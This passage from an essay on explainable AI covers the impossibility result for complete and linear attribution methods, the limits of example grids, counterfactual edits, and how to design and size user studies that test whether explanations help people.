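### Why this amounts to guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. In the example, one hypothesis is that the model's output rises as t increases from 1, and the other is that it falls. The user looks at the attributions and answers "rises" or "falls", perhaps with some randomness. The quality of the test depends on two numbers:

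- Sensitivity is the probability that the user answers "rises" when the output does rise, taken for the rising model on which the user does worst.
- Specificity is the probability that the user answers "falls" when the output does fall, taken for the falling model on which the user does worst.

A perfect test has a value of 1 for both. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method, and any way of turning its attributions into an answer,

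specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the model and answers "rises" with probability q has a sensitivity of q and a specificity of 1 − q. Such guessing already reaches the limit, so in the worst case no one can do better by looking at the attributions.

The example contains the main idea of the proof. Since f and g have the same attribution, the user has the same probability q of answering "rises" for both. Sensitivity can't exceed q, because f is one of the rising models, and specificity can't exceed 1 − q, because g is one of the falling ones, so their sum is at most 1. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because it makes it possible to change how the model responds to one feature without affecting the attributions of the others.

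The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the set of possible models includes pairs like f and g. This would fail if the user knew that the model was a straight line, and an attribution of 1 would then reveal a slope of 1. Neural networks easily satisfy the assumption because their slope can change almost anywhere.

The second is that the baseline lies outside the region the user is asking about. With a baseline of 0.9 in the example, the attribution would be 0.10 for f and −0.08 for g, and the user could tell them apart. With one feature, a complete attribution is just the difference between two outputs, so it is informative if the baseline happens to be a good point of comparison.

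### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose instead that the user state the question precisely and then run the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer it. To find out whether a higher income would help a loan applicant, the user varies the income, keeps everything else fixed, and compares the scores. To find out whether a classifier relies on the background, the user changes only the background and checks whether the output changes. The paper calls these tasks algorithmic recourse and identifying spurious features, and applies the theorem to both.

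In experiments with trained models on such tasks, complete and linear methods often did little better than guessing, so the problem is not confined to specially constructed functions. Repeatedly querying the model could outperform much more complicated attribution methods.

Their main drawback is the number of queries they need, which the paper puts at about 20,000, or 400 times the number of pictures in the grid used by Sixt and colleagues. That is no obstacle for a small classifier on the user's own computer, but it would cost $200 with a commercial service that charged one cent per picture. No one could look through 20,000 outputs either, so a program has to reduce them to an answer, which makes the method more of an automatic test than a display people learn from.

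The paper also proves a lower bound on the number of queries, and a simple calculation shows why there must be one. Suppose a model's output can change by at most 10 for each unit change in a feature, and the user wants to rule out any rise of more than 0.05 across a range one unit wide. Between two queries 0.01 apart, the output can rise by at most 10 × 0.005 = 0.05 and fall back unnoticed, so the user needs about 100 queries. Checking every combination of two features this finely takes about 10,000 queries, and three features take about a million.

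### How far the theorem reaches

Sensitivity and specificity are worst-case measures here. The theorem guarantees that any way of interpreting the attributions will fail on some models, but it doesn't give the share of real models on which it fails. An engineer whose classifiers mostly behave like f could get good answers from SHAP for years. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this with another result, which gives conditions under which an attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. How often trained networks meet such conditions is an empirical question.

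Many methods also fall outside the theorem. A plain gradient doesn't satisfy completeness, and in the example it would correctly give 1 for f and −1 for g. But it describes the model only in an extremely small region around the input. Counterfactuals, feature visualisations and written rationales aren't attributions. The theorem can't explain all the poor results of heatmaps in tests on people, because some heatmap methods, such as GradCAM, don't satisfy completeness.

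The theorem supports a baseline in which users choose the queries more than one that shows them a grid of sampled inputs, which may miss the useful ones. If t were 0 or 1 in every sampled input, the grid would look the same for f and g and would be no better than the attribution. A grid with inputs spread between 0 and 1 would show the difference, because g returns 1 at t = 0.5, whereas f returns 0.5.

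### What a sampled grid can miss

A grid can fail to show a real bias simply because it contains too few pictures. Suppose it has 25 red and 25 blue animals, and the network labels 60% of the red ones and 40% of the blue ones "Stretchy". The gap is 0.20, and its standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 25 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 25) ≈ 0.14.

The gap is about 1.4 standard errors, so a careful viewer should not be confident that colour matters. Reaching the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors would take roughly 46 pictures of each colour. Even then, if the true gap is 0.20, about half of all grids would fall short by chance. Reaching the threshold 80% of the time would take about 94 pictures of each colour, far more than people can comfortably compare by eye.

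This calculation uses only the labels. The grid also sorts the pictures by score, which gives viewers more information. But viewers have to judge several attributes at once, without counting, so the calculation may still overestimate how well they do. The calculation fits the finding that people often missed the faint colour bias when they used a grid.

A random sample can also miss rare cases. If one goat in 100 stands on grass, a random sample of 50 goats has a 61% chance of including no goats on grass. Users then can't tell from the grid whether the classifier responds to the animal or to the rocks.

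A grid can also hide a property that the model uses heavily. For example, a classifier might distinguish goats from sheep by how dark their coats are. A coat looks brighter in strong light, so the classifier subtracts the brightness of the background to correct for the lighting. If lighting has nothing to do with the kind of animal, dark and bright backgrounds will appear equally often in every column. A viewer will conclude that the background is irrelevant, even though brightening only the background would change the score.

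*Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses such properties, called suppressor variables, which help a model even though they are not themselves related to the answer. It reports that SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and several other methods give them importance. That could mislead someone who wants to know what distinguishes goats from sheep, but it correctly shows what the classifier uses, which the grid gets wrong.

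### Correlated attributes

More pictures would reduce the effects of chance, but they don't help when two attributes tend to occur together. Suppose a classifier uses only the background and labels an animal "goat" whenever the picture contains rocks. Of 100 goats, 80 are on rocks, and of 100 sheep, 20 are. If all the goats and none of the sheep have horns, the classifier will label 80% of the horned animals and 20% of the hornless ones "goat". Horns will seem to matter although they have no effect on the label, and the gap would still be 60 percentage points with a million photographs in the same proportions.

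A viewer can avoid the mistake by comparing animals on the same background. On grass, the classifier never predicts "goat", whether or not the animal has horns. But the viewer needs enough unusual pictures and has to think of the right comparison.

Correlation causes problems for attributions as well. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. Two equally good models may rely on different features in a correlated pair, such as income and education. A faithful ranking then has to put income first for one model and education first for the other, while a stable ranking has to be the same for both. A ranking can meet both requirements only by leaving the pair unranked, which makes it incomplete.

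Users sometimes need to know how models with the same outputs on a set of examples differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that models with equivalent predictions can have very different attributions, especially when one is a set of decision trees and the other a linear formula. If two models give the same pictures the same scores, their grids are identical, even if the models work differently. An attribution might reveal the difference, and so would an input on which the models disagree.

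### Changing one attribute at a time

When attributes are correlated, the direct way to test one is to edit it and leave the rest unchanged. If removing a goat's horns from a picture leaves the model's score the same, the horns did not matter for that picture, however often horns and rocks occur together elsewhere. Each picture is compared with its own edited version, so differences between animals can't create a false gap in scores either. The result may still not hold for other pictures.

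Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, showed that editing can change the conclusion of a real audit. An earlier study had found that commercial gender classifiers made the most errors on dark-skinned women, but in its photographs of members of parliament, skin colour was correlated with hair length. Balakrishnan's team trained two classifiers that made similar errors on these photographs, then tested them on 1,000 sets of eight synthetic faces. Each set covered every combination of two skin tones, two hair lengths and two genders.

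On the synthetic faces, changing the skin tone had no consistent effect on errors, but the classifiers made more errors on women with shorter hair. This is compatible with the earlier finding that the commercial systems failed dark-skinned women more often in photographs, but it suggests a cause other than skin tone, which would need a different fix. The researchers tested only their own classifiers, so the commercial systems might still respond to skin tone.

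The method works only if the edit changes nothing else that affects the output. At first, shortening the hair also made the faces look more masculine. Balakrishnan and colleagues corrected the editing procedure and had people rate every face so they could adjust for other unintended changes. They still found that earrings, which they had not measured, might have influenced the results. The slight background changes that misled some people in the counterfactual group were a similar problem.

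Changing one attribute of a text without changing others is just as hard. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied reward models, which score the answers of language models during training. They used a language model to rewrite texts to change one attribute, but the model also tended to correct spelling mistakes. To measure the resulting error, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and tested whether beginning with a vowel affected the score, when the true effect should be about zero.

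One review that began with a vowel and contained spelling errors scored −7.6. After the model rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it scored −5.6. The score rose because the rewrite also corrected the spelling, so comparing the rewrite with the original would wrongly suggest that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The researchers then had the model rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again, and it still scored −5.6. Both rewrites had correct spelling, so comparing them correctly shows that the initial vowel had no effect.

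Across the whole dataset, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos. The estimate from a single rewrite became increasingly wrong, as did a simple comparison between reviews that began with a vowel and reviews that began with a consonant. Reber and colleagues proved that rewriting twice gives the right average under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the effects of everything else. If the model fixed spelling only when it added a vowel, for example, the errors would not cancel.

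Edits also require someone to think of the attribute first, whereas a grid may reveal one that nobody had considered. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches in an AI agent that can look at the highest-scoring pictures, form a hypothesis, and test it by editing pictures or generating new ones. The agent then generates two more sets of pictures, with and without the suspected attribute, and starts again if the scores don't differ as expected. In one case, it first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by their educational setting. Among the new pictures, those of a child interacting with the bear scored highest, so the agent revised its hypothesis.

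## Designing a user study that can show an explanation helps

The experiments so far suggest a simple design. One group studies examples with the model's outputs and explanations, another studies the same examples and outputs without explanations, and both then do a task with known right answers. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used this design to test a new concept-based method on a biased classifier of huskies and wolves. People who had studied the explanations correctly predicted the classifier's output for 85% of new pictures, compared with 68% for those who had not (p = 0.03).

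So explanations can pass such a test. Most of the design work goes into preventing two errors: missing a real benefit and crediting the explanations with a benefit that came from something else.

### Choosing a task that leaves room for improvement

Researchers can score participants against known right answers if they plant a bias in the model and confirm it by editing one attribute at a time, as in the prediction-grid study. At least some of the model's faults should leave its predicted labels correct. People tend to reject a model when its labels are plainly wrong, so a study with only obvious faults could fail to show that a useful explanation helps.

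Guo and colleagues propose that, before recruiting anyone, researchers calculate how much better an ideal decision-maker would do with the details of each case than with only the overall odds. In their medical example, the details raised the ideal score by about a quarter. If the gain is close to zero, people can do nearly as well by treating every case alike, and even a perfect explanation can't help them much. Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations brought no significant improvement. Some of those tasks may have left little room for improvement.

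The next check is to run the exemplar baseline alone on a small group, as the grid study did. If nearly everyone succeeds, the task is too easy to show that anything works better. In Geng and colleagues' second task, with otters and beavers, people without explanations already averaged 89%. The group given the new method averaged 98%, which is most of the improvement possible, but the paper reports significant differences only from two older concept-based methods, not from the group without explanations. A task so hard that everyone guesses also hides differences.

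### Deciding what each group sees

The exemplar baseline should contain exactly the same inputs as the explanation condition. Otherwise, people might do better with the explanations only because they saw more of the model's behaviour. A group may also do better because it spent more time on the task. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of how people interpret explanations of credit decisions, the baseline group took about 10 minutes on average and the two groups with additional help took about 16. Researchers can fix the viewing time, or at least record and report it.

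A label-only control, with the same pictures and labels in random order, shows how much people gain from seeing the pictures sorted by score. The design also needs a placebo explanation. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), a study with 1,150 participants, used a heatmap of the visually striking parts of the picture, computed without any information about the classifier. On a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, people averaged 62% with examples alone, slightly less with the placebo, and 82% with GradCAM, so the improvement must have come from what the GradCAM heatmaps showed. But on a set of pictures that a classifier often got wrong, none of the six heatmap methods clearly helped.

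How a display is described can also influence people. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, had 369 people solve word puzzles and falsely told some that an AI was adapting the difficulty to suit them. This description raised people's expectations of their own performance but made no significant difference to their errors. Researchers should therefore introduce every display in the same words, rather than calling one a new AI explanation and another a control.

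A more demanding baseline would let people choose their own inputs. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) showed all participants 20 restaurant reviews with a classifier's output for each, and let some participants also enter reviews of their own. About a fifth of those participants never did, and those who did were not significantly better at predicting the classifier's outputs. Letting people query a model is evidently not enough if they don't know which queries would be useful, so a study with this baseline should include some practice at choosing them.

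### Scoring decisions

Schuff and colleagues also measured how predictable the classifier seemed to people. Some participants saw the importance of each word as a heatmap and others saw the same numbers as a bar chart. The heatmaps made the classifier feel more predictable, but the format had no significant effect on how well people predicted it. When the researchers added randomness to the classifier, people predicted it less accurately but felt it was just as predictable as before. With 25 people in each condition, the study could have missed a moderate effect of the explanations on accuracy, but it still shows that people can misjudge how well they understand a classifier.

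Even a good baseline is therefore of limited use if the researchers collect only ratings. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) showed 38 volunteers the ten pictures that most activated a concept, with or without heatmaps, and asked how interpretable the concept was. The heatmaps raised the average rating by about half a point out of five for concepts from the network's early layers. This properly compares heatmaps with examples alone, but it doesn't show that anyone understood the concepts correctly. The published comparison also covers only concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without heatmaps. Concepts with unusually low scores in one group tend to score higher in another by chance, so some of the increase might have appeared without heatmaps.

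For forward simulation, people should study the explanations first and then predict the model's outputs without them. Colin, Fel and colleagues point out that an explanation on the test case can reveal the model's answer, so participants could score perfectly without learning anything about the model.

### How many people a study needs

For a comparison of two groups, the usual formula for the number of people in each is

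n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers that the researchers expect. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The squared gap in the denominator makes small differences very expensive to detect, since halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people.

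In the grid study, 59.2% of people with the grid and 82.3% of people with counterfactuals recognised the colour bias. Detecting a true gap of this size takes

n = 7.84 × (0.592 × 0.408 + 0.823 × 0.177) / 0.231² ≈ 57 people per group.

The overall scores were much closer, at 80.8% and 84.5%. Detecting that gap would take about 1,640 people per group if each person gave one answer, or about 330 if each gave five independent answers. But someone who misunderstands the display will probably get several answers wrong, so researchers multiply the number of people by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.2, the 330 people become about 590. With the 71 and 62 people they analysed, Sixt and colleagues could reliably detect only an overall gap of about 8 points or more, even if the answers were independent.

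The figure of 57 is also optimistic because it comes from an unplanned comparison that only just reached significance, and differences selected this way tend to be larger than the true ones. A better starting point is the smallest improvement that would justify using the new method.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a p-value threshold of 0.005, instead of 0.05, for new causal claims. This would raise the number of people needed from 57 to about 97. The result for huskies and wolves in *VisionLogic*, at p = 0.03, would not meet this threshold.

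### Reading a result of no difference

When a test finds no significant difference, equivalence testing can show whether the two displays are about equally good or the study was just too small:

1. Before collecting data, the researchers choose a margin, δ, which is the largest difference that would not matter in practice.
2. They test whether they can reject a true difference of δ or more in favour of the new method.
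3. They test whether they can reject a true difference of δ or more in favour of the baseline.
4. If they can reject both at the 5% level, they conclude that the displays are equivalent within the margin.

The last three steps amount to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ.

Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points. For the counterfactual group's lead of 3.7 points in the grid study, again assuming independent answers, the 90% interval runs from about −1 to 8.5. It includes zero, so the study did not show a difference, but it also extends beyond 5, so the study did not show equivalence. If both displays really led to 81% correct answers, the number of answers needed for an 80% chance of showing equivalence would be

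(1.645 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.81 × 0.19 / 0.05² ≈ 1,050 per group,

or about 210 people with five independent answers each.

Someone who only wants to know whether the cheaper grid is good enough can look at just the upper end of the interval, because it doesn't matter to them whether the grid is much better.

### A worked design for a new heatmap method

Suppose a team has developed a heatmap method and believes that it helps people find a classifier's biases.

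The team renders pictures of two invented animals, so that no one has prior ideas about them. The animals differ in the position of their legs. Each picture also has an ear tag, a tail, a patch of ground, a fence and some sky, all in different places because a heatmap can't separate features that overlap. The team trains a classifier to rely on the legs, the tag and the ground. It then edits each attribute in turn to check that changing these three consistently changes the score and changing the other three hardly affects it.

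In the study's pictures, the fence usually appears with one of the animals, although the classifier ignores it. This lets the team test whether people can distinguish what the model uses from what merely accompanies its answers, which the grid study did not test. The team uses only pictures that the classifier labels correctly.

Everyone sees 50 pictures, each with a second copy beside it, and has the same time to study them. The team randomly assigns people to four groups:

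- Labels: both copies are plain, and the pictures are in random order with their predicted labels.
- Grid: both copies are plain, and the pictures are in five columns by score.
- Placebo: the pictures are in the same grid, but the second copy has a heatmap of where people tend to look.
- New method: the pictures are in the same grid, but the second copy has the new heatmap.

Participants then mark each of the six attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier. The main measure is the share of correct answers, which the planned test compares between the new method and the grid. As a secondary task, participants predict the classifier's output for new pictures without heatmaps, including some in which the tag or the ground points to the wrong animal.

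Suppose people get 70% of the answers right in a pilot with the grid alone, and the team considers a gain of 10 points worth having. Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% takes about 290 answers per group, or 73 people if each gives six answers and the correlation between a person's answers is 0.1. Showing that two groups differ by less than 10 points takes about 90 people per group, so the team aims for that number. If it expects to exclude a fifth of the participants, it has to recruit about 450 people in all.

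| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| New heatmaps beat both the grid and the placebo | The heatmaps told people something that the sorted outputs did not |
| New and placebo heatmaps beat the grid by similar amounts | People probably looked more carefully when there was any heatmap |
| New heatmaps beat the labels but are equivalent to the grid | Sorting the pictures by score does about as well, at much lower cost |
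| New heatmaps beat the placebo but not the grid | The placebo may have misled people, and the new method has no demonstrated benefit |
| New heatmaps lead to more correct answers on relevant attributes and more false alarms | People became readier to call anything relevant |
| The grid beats the new heatmaps | The heatmaps distracted or misled people |
| New heatmaps and the grid don't differ significantly, and the interval extends beyond 10 points | The study was too small to decide |

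The team should also report the answers for each attribute separately, because the effect on the overall score depends on how many misleading attributes the team chose to include. If the new heatmaps help people dismiss the fence but make no difference for the other attributes, they improve on the grid in a case it handles badly. But if the study included five attributes like the fence, almost any faithful heatmap would beat the grid overall.

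### Exclusions and preregistration

People can fail a task because they misunderstood the instructions, and such failures are weak evidence about the explanation. Sixt and colleagues let people retry each comprehension test once. In their main study, they replaced 145 people who failed a test twice, skipped a video, ran out of time or withdrew. They also paid £0.40 for each correct answer to encourage effort.

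The later exclusions were less clear-cut. Two researchers read the written answers to decide whom to remove, and their initial agreement was only moderately high. The preregistration allowed for this step, but it still required judgement, and the three groups lost unequal numbers of people. It is safer to hide each person's group from the researchers as far as possible and to report the results with and without the exclusions.

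Preregistration also lets readers see when the analysis changes. For their first study, Sixt and colleagues planned one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction, but reported two-sided tests. The change is no cause for concern because it made the tests stricter, but readers could not have checked that without the original plan.

### What such a study costs

Sixt and colleagues spent about £5,000, including pilot studies, software licences and both main studies. They estimate that repeating the two studies would cost about £2,500 without the licences, and that testing one new method against the grid would cost about £1,400. If the £1,400 assumes 80 people per group, as in their own study, it comes to nearly £9 per person. At that rate, the four-group design above would cost about £4,000. These amounts don't include the researchers' time.

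Colin, Fel and colleagues report a much lower cost of about $50 per method and task, for 30 people who each spent 5 to 8 minutes. The cost is lower partly because they expect later researchers to compare new methods with the results already collected. Reusing results is risky, because the group without explanations averaged 62% on huskies and wolves in their study but 68% when Geng and colleagues ran an adapted version. A new method could appear to gain 6 points just because its participants or pictures were different, so each study should recruit its own baseline group.

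### Published checklists

Rong and colleagues give a checklist for user studies. Before the study, researchers should define what they are measuring, choose a task of balanced difficulty that is close to the real application, run a pilot and preregister the plan. They should include a group without explanations and, if they are comparing methods, a group with other explanations, such as random ones. During the study, they should follow a script, avoid hinting at the answers they hope for, and check that participants are paying attention. Afterwards, they should check the assumptions of their statistical tests and report exactly who took part and what each group saw. Rong and colleagues also recommend checking beforehand that the explanations are faithful to the model, since a study of unfaithful ones may measure only a placebo effect.

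The checklist doesn't include an exemplar baseline. Researchers could follow every item and still credit an explanation with what people would have learned from a few dozen examples.

Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies and found that 88% gave no reason for their sample size, even though the reviewers counted a limited budget as a reason. In 68% of the papers, the conclusions were about people or users in general, not just the kind of people who took part. Among the quantitative studies, those with broad conclusions did not have significantly larger samples (p = 0.061), although they did when the reviewers excluded papers that had not been peer reviewed (p = 0.027).

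Peters and Carman recommend that journals require a justification of the sample size, a report of participants' relevant background, and a statement of whom the results apply to. Background matters because people who know machine learning may read a heatmap differently. Yet 107 of the 152 studies that presented their participants as lay users gave no indication that they had asked about it. *Explanation Navigator*, a recent study, calculated in advance that it needed 53 people per group to detect a medium-sized effect, and reported that 71% of participants had less than moderate familiarity with AI.

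### Objections to requiring an exemplar baseline

Examples work well for pictures because people can take in 50 at a glance, but 50 contracts of 2,000 words each would take about seven hours to read. Researchers could give both groups the same reading time instead of the same number of documents, or show only short extracts, but an extract may leave out the part that determined the output. Privacy can also rule out examples, since a hospital usually can't show one patient's records to another. Rare failures are hard to show too. If a model fails once in 10,000 cases, a random sample of 50 has about a 0.5% chance of containing a failure, and researchers can deliberately include failures only if someone has already found them.

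These are good reasons not to require a grid in every study. The baseline should be the best low-effort alternative the intended users would have. For a patient, that may be the prediction alone, so a label-only control is enough. For an engineer with access to the same hospital's data, the baseline would include other cases, and an explanation that can't improve on those cases is of little use to that engineer.

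Another objection is that explanations have purposes other than prediction. Peters and Carman note that many ethical frameworks require explanations so that people can object to an AI's decision. A rejected loan applicant doesn't need to predict how the model would treat other applicants, and seeing 50 of their applications might not help in an appeal. But researchers could test this purpose too, by putting errors into some applicants' records and measuring how often people notice them and appeal successfully, with and without the explanation. Someone might still argue that people are owed a reason for a decision even if it doesn't help them, and no user study could refute that.

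Colin, Fel and colleagues draw on psychological research in which explanations serve to help people learn rules they can apply to new cases. If learning is the goal, the test should come after people stop seeing the explanations, perhaps days later. A group that studies only examples is then an especially natural comparison, because examples are another way to learn.

Simplified tasks may not predict what happens in real work, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Rong and colleagues cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people's results when predicting an AI's output did not match their results when using the AI to make decisions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also lists short, artificial tasks among the threats to generalising from a trial. A method that succeeds on simple invented animals may still fail elsewhere, even if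 a method that fails on them would also fail on natural pictures.

An inexpensive artificial task is therefore most useful for ruling methods out. A method that passes still needs testing with its intended users on their own cases, as in the second fraud experiment. That test should include any examples those users could already look up.
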